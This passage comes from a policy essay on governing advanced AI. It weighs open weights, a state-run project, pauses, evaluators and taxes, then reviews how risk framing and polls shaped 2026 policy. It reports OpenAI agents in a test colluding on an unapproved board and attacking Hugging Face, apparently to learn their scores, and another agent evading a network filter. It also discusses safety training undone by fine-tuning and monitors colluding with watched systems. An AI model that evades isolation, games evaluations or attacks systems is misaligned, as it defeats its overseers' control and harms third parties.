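Barak also points out that limiting the strongest models to armies and AI laboratories would reserve them for the riskiest uses. He argues that if a model is reliable enough to help run a war or train its own successor, its maker should be able to release it safely. Critics can reply that a public model has to withstand a billion users, some of them malicious. Barak accepts that the two settings differ, but thinks failures in a closed setting are more likely to go unnoticed. He would also rely on detecting misuse, because the risk of exposure may deter a North Korean intelligence officer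 who would have little to lose from a refusal.

Detection doesn't work for open weights, because anyone can run a downloaded model in private. Users can also remove its safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could undo the safety training of one of OpenAI's models by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI can withdraw a model from its service, but nobody can recall copies of an open model that people have downloaded.

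That permanence is also the main attraction of open weights for people who fear concentrated power. Carvalho argues that if small organisations could run advanced AI on their own computers, the leading companies could no longer threaten to cut off a customer or a whole country. He still expects some concentration of power to remain, because profits might move to companies that build applications, just as Google and Facebook, rather than equipment makers, came to dominate the internet. A government could also restore the leading companies' hold by restricting open models in the name of security.

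### Should one state-run project build the strongest AI?

The strongest form of control would be a single government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Its advocates worry most about theft and rushed development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose argument Carvalho summarises, thinks only a state can protect advanced models from foreign spies. A single project would also end the race between domestic companies, so none would skip safety tests to beat another.

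Concentrating advanced AI development in a single project could reduce the chance that someone loses control of it. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of losing control. If five developers build it independently, the chance that at least one loses control is 23%, against 5% for a single project. But five companies that use similar methods will probably succeed or fail together, in which case five are hardly more dangerous than one. The single project's risk might also be higher than 5% if it were racing a foreign rival in secret, with no domestic competitors to expose its mistakes. Carvalho adds that nobody knows the best way to develop AI, so it helps to have several groups trying different methods.

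The project could also provoke the war it was meant to avoid, since a rival would see it as a bid for dominance. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

The most serious objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power at home. When Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, and Anthropic could go to court. With a single project, the government would have no other supplier, and there would be no independent company to challenge it in court. Supporters could answer that Congress set up a joint committee in 1946 to oversee atomic energy and could do the same for AI. That precedent is imperfect because AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can draft laws, read citizens' messages and advise the committee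 that oversees it.

Carvalho expects a less formal process, in which a few favoured companies gradually merge with the military and the intelligence agencies, starting with public money and state protection. He cites Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres that companies led by OpenAI announced at the White House in January 2025. Such a partnership could concentrate nearly as much power as a state project, without a law that defined its limits. Opponents of a formal project therefore still have to say what rules should apply to these partnerships.

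As a compromise, the state could guard the data centres and test the models while several companies went on competing. This would protect against theft and leave customers and staff somewhere else to go, but the companies would still be in a race.

### Sabotage, slowdowns, evaluators and taxes

MAIM relies on states sabotaging their rivals, which is meant to prevent any state from dominating the others. The side effects are mostly domestic. A government that expects sabotage will want guards, secrecy and powers to search for spies, and these emergency measures weaken courts and legislatures.

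An agreed slowdown seems an obvious remedy for both war and loss of control, and Barak thinks the best reason for one is to let safety research catch up. But he points out that "pause" can mean stopping the training of larger models, all AI research, or the wider use of existing models. If only training stops, companies may compete even harder for customers before it resumes, and states may do research right up to the permitted limit.

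A pause could also protect whoever leads when it starts, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that tested a weapon before 1967. Inspections intrusive enough to enforce a pause could give the inspectors a lot of power, though Barak was pleasantly surprised by the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, which includes open research and wide access to AI.

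Carvalho thinks a deliberate slowdown is nearly impossible, both because of rivalry with China and because Western governments have promised pensions and healthcare that they can't afford without growth from AI. The US Treasury puts the government's unfunded commitments over 75 years at $79.5 trillion, nearly all of it for Social Security and Medicare. A slowdown would give workers time to adjust but might make it harder to pay for their retirement. Governments could still slow down and raise taxes or cut benefits instead, though both are unpopular.

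Using outside evaluators conflicts with fewer other aims. They make loss of control less likely and also check on a company's leaders, but they make its models harder to secure. The earlier auditing experiment suggested that evaluators need access to a model's weights or training data, and each person with that access is one more whom a spy could bribe. If the government then insists on choosing the evaluators for security reasons, it can exclude its critics.

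A capital tax helps people who live on wages or public payments but could make the state dependent on the owners it taxes. In the invented country where AI raised owners' income to 180, a 25% tax brought in 45 from owners and 5 from workers. If the government then broke up an AI monopoly, cutting owners' income to 150 and saving customers 30 through lower prices, revenue would fall from 50 to 42.5. The treasury would therefore have a reason to leave the monopoly alone. Carvalho expects AI companies to bargain over their taxes and gain a say in how governments spend the money. Companies can also escape much of a foreign country's tax by having a subsidiary in a tax haven charge for the use of their software.

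In the table, "shown" means that the way the technology works, experiments or public records support the effect. Everything else rests on arguments or models.

| Measure | War | Incomes | Concentration of power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Worse if rivals start secret programmes | Worse for small firms without access | Worse, because insiders have better tools than their overseers | Unclear: fewer people can tamper with models, but fewer notice failures |
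| Open weights | Better if states stay closer together | Better for users, with little help for wages | Better, because the maker can't cut users off (shown) | Worse, because users can remove safeguards (shown) |
| One state-run project | Worse if rivals see a bid for dominance | Depends on who gets the profits | Worse | Better if it ends the race at home |
| Sabotage of rivals | Better if the threat deters, worse if it escalates | Worse if attacks spread to power grids | Worse at home, better abroad | Better if it stops a reckless project |
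| Agreed slowdown | Better if both sides can verify it | More time to adjust, less growth | Worse if it protects today's leaders | Better if researchers use the time |
| Outside evaluators | Little effect unless rivals trust them | Little effect | Better if they are independent | Better, because auditors can find hidden objectives (shown in a test) |
| Capital tax | Worse if the taxing state falls behind and panics | Better, because transfers reduce poverty (shown) | Better at high rates, worse if the state depends on the owners | Little effect |

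None of the entries about war is rated "shown". Governments have bombed reactors without starting a war, but nobody has sabotaged a rival's AI programme on a large scale, run a state monopoly on AI or agreed to a slowdown.

### The narrow corridor

Whether a country needs more control or more distribution may depend on how strong its state already is. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Acemoglu and Robinson. Free societies survive only while the state and the rest of society are roughly balanced in power. On one side of the corridor is the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. On the other is the "despotic Leviathan", a state so strong that nobody can restrain it. (Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.)

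The corridor is narrow because governments and citizens both keep seeking power, and because the right balance differs from country to country. New technology can also push a country out of the corridor. Factories brought workers together, which made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining.

AI could make monitoring cheap enough for a state to punish every minor offence. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's 2022 recall of self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers do this all the time and the police mostly overlook it, but when software does it, regulators can see every case. Many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully, so perfect enforcement would make a country much less free without any change in the law, though it might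 also push legislators to repeal bad laws.

On the other hand, people and companies could use AI to create false identities, hide money in complicated financial structures, or do more than officials can keep track of. If AI spread faster among private groups than in government, the state might lose the ability to govern.

So the same measure can help one country and harm another. A ban on open weights might protect order where criminals are better equipped than the police, but remove one of the last checks on a government that already watches everyone. It is hard to tell which case applies, because a state can be too strong and too weak at once. It might track every payment its citizens make and still fail to stop AI-run fraud from abroad. Bales similarly allows for weak states in some places or respects and overbearing ones in others. The corridor is therefore more useful for judging particular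 powers than whole countries.

Bullock and colleagues look for measures that keep a country inside the corridor, including technology that lets an inspector confirm one fact without reading the whole record. They also want meaningful human oversight of AI in government and rules that regulators can adapt as AI changes.

### Who would accept which trade

People can disagree about a measure even when they agree about its effects. Suppose a state-run project would cut the combined chance of war and loss of control from 10% to 6% but raise the chance of a permanent tyranny from 2% to 5%. Someone who thinks these catastrophes are equally bad would support the project, because it removes four percentage points of risk and adds three, but someone who thinks permanent tyranny is more than a third worse than the others would oppose it. These figures are invented, and in practice people disagree about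 the probabilities at least as much as about how bad each catastrophe would be.

People who favour concentrated power usually think that a single mistake or attacker could do irreparable harm. The best-known version of this argument is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that if some future technology let a small group devastate civilisation, preventing this might take extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Someone who believes that AI is such a technology could accept heavy surveillance as necessary for survival.

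The main question is whether defences can keep up with attacks, because a country has far less need to watch everybody if vaccines, screening and patches can limit the damage. Barak thinks defences can probably keep up with cyberattacks but is unsure about biological attacks, so even someone who shares his dislike of control might accept strict rules for a few laboratories.

Barak and Carvalho both think competition protects people. If customers can switch to another AI supplier, no company can easily dictate terms to them, and a government that wants to misuse AI has to win over several companies instead of one. Carvalho therefore wants competition authorities to look at how much of the economy one person controls, as well as prices. In his example, somebody buys 51% of a company, which buys 51% of ten others, each of which buys 51% of ten more. That person controls companies worth $300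 billion but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits.

Carvalho also explains why a government might prefer less competition. Companies with rivals earn less and so have less to invest, and they may take more risks with safety. Competition that protects customers can therefore make a loss of control more likely. A government can reduce this conflict by requiring the same safety tests of every developer, so that companies still compete on price and quality but can't get ahead by skipping the tests. The requirement works only within that government's reach, and a foreign company that ignored it would gain an advantage.

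The same disagreement arises between countries. Carvalho wants democracies other than the United States to develop their own "sovereign" AI, so that no American company could hold their economies to ransom. Japan, France and others are already building supercomputers for this. Someone who mainly fears loss of control would worry that more developers mean more chances of an accident. Someone who mainly fears war might welcome the programmes if they made American dominance less likely, or oppose them if they gave China a reason to speed up.

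The groups are most likely to agree on measures that require little sacrifice from any group. People who fear for their incomes have no reason to oppose outside evaluators, and people who fear AI takeover lose little from a well-designed capital tax. Open weights and a state-run project are much harder to compromise on, because the feature of each that attracts one group alarms another.

### Measures that help on several counts

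Better defences may be the best example of a measure that reduces several dangers at once. Barak lists early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines, checks on orders for custom DNA, and security help for small institutions. These would limit what terrorists could do with AI, and the first two would also help in a natural pandemic. Unlike fortified data centres, they threaten no rival. In Barak's story, the government takes the strongest models away from the public after a terrorist attack, and a secret race follows. Preventing or containing the attack would also remove the reason for that race.

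Safety research makes loss of control less likely, and governments cannot rely on AI without it. But an AI that reliably follows instructions will also follow instructions from someone plotting to seize power, so the research protects against concentrated power only if the law limits the orders officials may give.

One alternative is to train AI to recognise and resist abuses of power. Barak doubts that this would work, because he thinks a model in a classified facility would have too little information about the world to detect a plot. He also doesn't want AI systems deciding for themselves when to leak state secrets. He would rather use AI as a monitor for courts, legislatures and inspectors. An AI monitor can read every document, and because its operators can erase its memory afterwards, they could show it secrets they wouldn't show a human inspector.

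This depends on the monitor not siding with the system it watches. Barak thinks current models usually fail by misreading a task or pursuing it too eagerly, and don't secretly work towards their own goals. He admits this could change as they improve. Using monitors from a different developer would reduce the risk, which is another reason not to let a single project build all the strongest AI.

Bales suggests that anyone who takes his model seriously should prioritize preventing concentration of power, which plays a part in each of his routes to catastrophe, and protecting society's ability to think about problems and act on them together. Sharing the gains from AI early would serve both aims, because people who have kept their incomes are less likely to support a panicked ban or a leader who promises to override the courts. Barak expects faster growth to make a bigger safety net affordable.

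Research on verification would also help in several ways. If inspectors could confirm that a data centre wasn't training a dangerous model, without reading everything else on its computers, a rival would have less reason to attack it and the government would have less excuse for secrecy. The inspectors might also gain less power from the job. Barak points out that such verification is technically hard, because a developer may be able to disguise training as the ordinary use of a finished model.

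## How the chosen description affects the public and governments

Governments choose among these measures while voters, companies and campaigners disagree about which danger is most urgent. The way people describe a danger can change how much others worry about it and which remedy they want. Researchers have tested both effects, mostly on the public rather than on officials.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

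Critics often complain that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and lost jobs. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

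One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper so that only the topic would differ. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing.

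| Rating | Earlier experiment | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, could be chance |
| How much present harms would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |
| How likely present harms are (1 to 10) | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |

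Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted the results for the risk that some would look true by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics, and it did not reappear in the larger repeat. People in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or jobs. People can worry about several risks at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on rogue AI has a month less for biased hiring software. The experiments did not test that kind of distraction.

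Extinction warnings can persuade people who come to listen. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and debate at Harvard. Afterwards, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The event had no comparison group, its audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the book being discussed, so the result shows little about the general public.

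Campaigners who want to reach the wider public may do better by talking about jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes, and each person picked the most and least compelling from 15 sets of four. Jobs came first, children's safety also did well, and existential risk came last overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest people, while those about inequality appealed most to people aged 25 to 34.

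The method measures which message people prefer, but not whether they would sign a petition. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on fear of job loss to win support for rules on dangerous AI. The team also tested only three messages per theme, so one odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

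Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test in October 2025. The following summer, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which liberals and conservatives reacted to messages as they heard them. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), groups in July heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers instead described how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and participants in both camps began to find a catastrophe plausible. Most had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

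The firm does not say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the attack may not explain the whole difference. Still, it makes sense that people who distrust technology executives would respond better to an event than to a prediction. The July groups had supported all six proposed rules, including a "kill switch" and government testing, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so supporters of those rules may not need to convince people of the risk of extinction first.

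### The race to win and the war to avoid

Writers can use the rivalry between the United States and China to argue for opposite policies. Describing AI as a race suggests that the United States should speed up, while warning that the race could end in a war suggests that it should look for an agreement.

A 2019 American survey, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, compared these messages directly. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. One group then read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Two other groups read that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, one with a quotation from Elon Musk and the other with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

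Only the Musk version had a clear effect. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%, but it did not significantly increase support for cooperating with China. The Hawking version contained the same warning without having that effect, so either the speaker mattered or the result was partly due to chance. The researchers measured how three messages affected support for two policies, and one clear result in six comparisons is weak evidence. The survey is also seven years old.

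Its most useful finding may be that many Americans do not see investing in military AI and cooperating with China as alternatives. Views on the two were almost unrelated, and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted the investment. An advocate of arms control therefore has to explain why an arms build-up would make an agreement harder to reach.

Politicians in Washington usually talk about AI as a race to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how they use this race to oppose regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the subject in 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea of a race. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that sells data and software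 to the Pentagon, told Trump in January 2025 that America must win the "AI war". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

China may not be racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was built and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". The paper adds that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". This qualification matters because a government that wanted a decisive lead would have reason to hide its efforts.

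The story of a race can also do harm if it is false. Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that talk of a race increases mistrust when the two countries most need to cooperate. If leaders who expect a decisive first-mover advantage are more likely to attack, as Burdette and Demelash found, then people who exaggerate the race in order to win a contract or defeat a bill could make war more likely.

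### What voters put first

American voters care less about the AI race with China than their president does. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, compared with slightly less than half for competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the pollsters' own summary, also puts workers and human control first.

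American leadership in AI looks more popular in polls that don't ask people to choose between it and safety. In June the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Americans consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% consider it not too important or not at all important. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, people rated the importance of American dominance from 0 to 10, and RAND concluded that the public broadly agrees with the White House. But when Change Research asked voters to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). These results are compatible, because someone can want their country to lead and still refuse to give up safety for it.

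Fear of job loss has grown quickly. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points in a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). In April, 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation, but more, 63%, thought it hurt privacy (Fox News, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

By September, human survival had also become a common worry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. They were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters oppose companies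 building superintelligent AI. These figures are consistent with the low score of existential risk in the message test, because a person who tells a pollster they are worried about extinction may still find a message about losing their job more compelling.

These polls seldom mention concentration of power by name. In a June survey of 2,511 working-class voters, described in The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters*, 73% agreed that "AI should work for working people, not just make billionaires richer". Few people would object to that statement, and the advocacy group that commissioned the poll wants politicians to campaign on the issue. The answers show resentment about who gains from AI, but not whether voters fear that those who gain could escape the control of elections and courts. War is also largely missing, because pollsters who ask about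 China usually ask who should lead in AI.

In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues wrote that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Six months later, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Outside the United States, people in a seven-country experiment chose between pairs of invented rules for AI at work, in policing and in war (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They tended to prefer safety to innovation and international rules to national ones, but nationalists had hardly any preference for international rules. Describing AI as a race between countries probably works best on people who already see it that way. More hopefully, Engagious spoke to some conservative American men who feared that rules at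 home would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### Who gains from talk of catastrophe?

James O'Sullivan's *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay from December 2025, argues that warnings about an all-powerful future AI give authority to the people building it, who can then present themselves as the only ones able to control it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in 2023 that talk of the end of humanity suits technology companies because it distracts from the harm their products do now. An opinion piece in The Wire Science argues that companies warn about a hypothetical threat because doing so costs them much less than dealing with present harms.

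Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the same pattern in scholarship and lawmaking. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that many made bold claims with little support, while few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This is a fair criticism of those papers, and it supports writers who put concentration of power first. But the sample leaves out everything that had not appeared in an indexed journal by September 2024, including much of the technical work on deceptive models.

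Their claims about lawmaking are weaker and come from their introduction, not from the review. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a 2023 speech. They add that the centre helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed it, which is hard to explain if the language of catastrophe serves large companies. Bareis and colleagues also say that Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel helped move the extinction agenda to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen has publicly attacked that agenda for years.

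Many of the people who warn about AI also have little to gain from doing so. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about its dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement, is a university professor. The executives may still have a commercial motive, since their companies might gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, but these cases show that the warnings did not start as a sales pitch.

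A person's motive for giving a warning is also poor evidence of whether the warning is true. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that a larger possible disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. By itself, that rule would let anyone demand attention by imagining a bigger disaster, so it should apply only when there is some evidence that the disaster could happen. The critics have a stronger case about remedies. If a chief executive warns of catastrophe and then proposes that only companies like his should have the strongest models, legislators should examine the proposal for self-interest even if they accept the warning.

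### From the Hugging Face attack to the White House accord

In the second half of 2026, several people described the danger of AI differently within a few weeks of each other, which allows a rough test of how descriptions affect policy.

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would score them. People described this as a loss of control. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had since paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. According to Reuters,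 OpenAI then called for mandatory national safety rules.

Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", put the speed of development first. He wrote that AI had begun to contribute to its own improvement across the industry, and he asked for outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. In January he had put more weight on keeping democracies ahead. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators, which each company could bring in alone, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

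The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council on 23 September that AI could be a risk to everyone. The American-Chinese dialogue announced two days later came out of the meeting between Trump and Xi rather than from the Security Council session.

Trump put the rivalry with China first. He had already said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

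Senator Bernie Sanders describes AI risk mainly in terms of workers and the owners of AI. He has proposed an AI tax, and The New Republic notes that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also published a plan on data centres, which voters associate with higher electricity bills.

| Event or speaker | Danger put first | What followed or what they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Loss of control | A two-week pause in some training, a Senate inquiry |
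| Amodei's essay | AI that speeds up its own development | Promises by two companies to admit evaluators |
| UN briefing | A risk to everyone | An American-Chinese dialogue, agreed separately |
| Trump and the accord | Falling behind China | Voluntary controls, with no slowdown |
| Sanders | Lost jobs and the owners' gains | A proposed AI tax and a plan on data centres |

The policies mostly match the descriptions, but this doesn't show that the descriptions caused them. Trump opposed regulation long before September and may talk about China because it supports a view he already held. Incidents seem to have had more effect than speeches. No speech in September led a company to do anything as expensive as OpenAI's response to an incident that month. On 20 September one of its agents slipped past a network filter during training, and the company said it would pause nearly all other work in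 which its most capable models use tools. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, according to a Reuters report of 28 September.

None of the steps that companies or the White House took in those weeks would replace lost wages, although voters rank protecting workers as high as keeping AI under human control. No one limited how much power an AI company or a president may hold, either. The accord leaves the companies largely responsible for policing themselves, so it matters which dangers they are willing to admit.

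### What large companies leave out

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, checked 539 annual reports, ethics policies and similar public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for the same 24 risks that their Delphi panel had rated. They took the 100 companies with the highest market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. A language model coded the passages, and people checked the result for every company and every risk.

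Not one of the 200 companies acknowledged power centralisation. The figures for the risks closest to this subject were:

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination (the most common) | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| AI misalignment | 2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% |
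| Power centralisation | 0% |

Almost a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 did the same. By contrast, when Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel of experts to name the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

A company has good reason to mention fraud or discrimination, which could cost it money or lead to a lawsuit. If it wrote that its own industry might gain too much power, it would help the competition authorities. The pattern fits the critics' charge that companies talk about the dangers that suit them, but not the narrower charge that they talk up runaway AI. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest companies, two acknowledged misalignment and 11 acknowledged discrimination.

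The sample of 200 companies left out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders warn the most, because neither was listed when the researchers drew it. Amodei has named AI companies among those who might seize power, and a new sample would probably include Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November. The documents also date from early 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. None of the 200 companies acknowledged power centralisation, but the researchers' margin of error allows for up to 27 that do among the largest 1,000. A company may also manage a risk without publishing anything about it, though outsiders would probably not know.

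Saeri and colleagues want governments or investors to require a standard set of disclosures, with extra ones for each company's industry and role in AI. They point to the British rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European firms. Power over a government has no unit of measurement as emissions do, so under a rule on power centralisation companies would have to report indirect measures, such as how many ministries depend on their models and how quickly those ministries could switch to another supplier.
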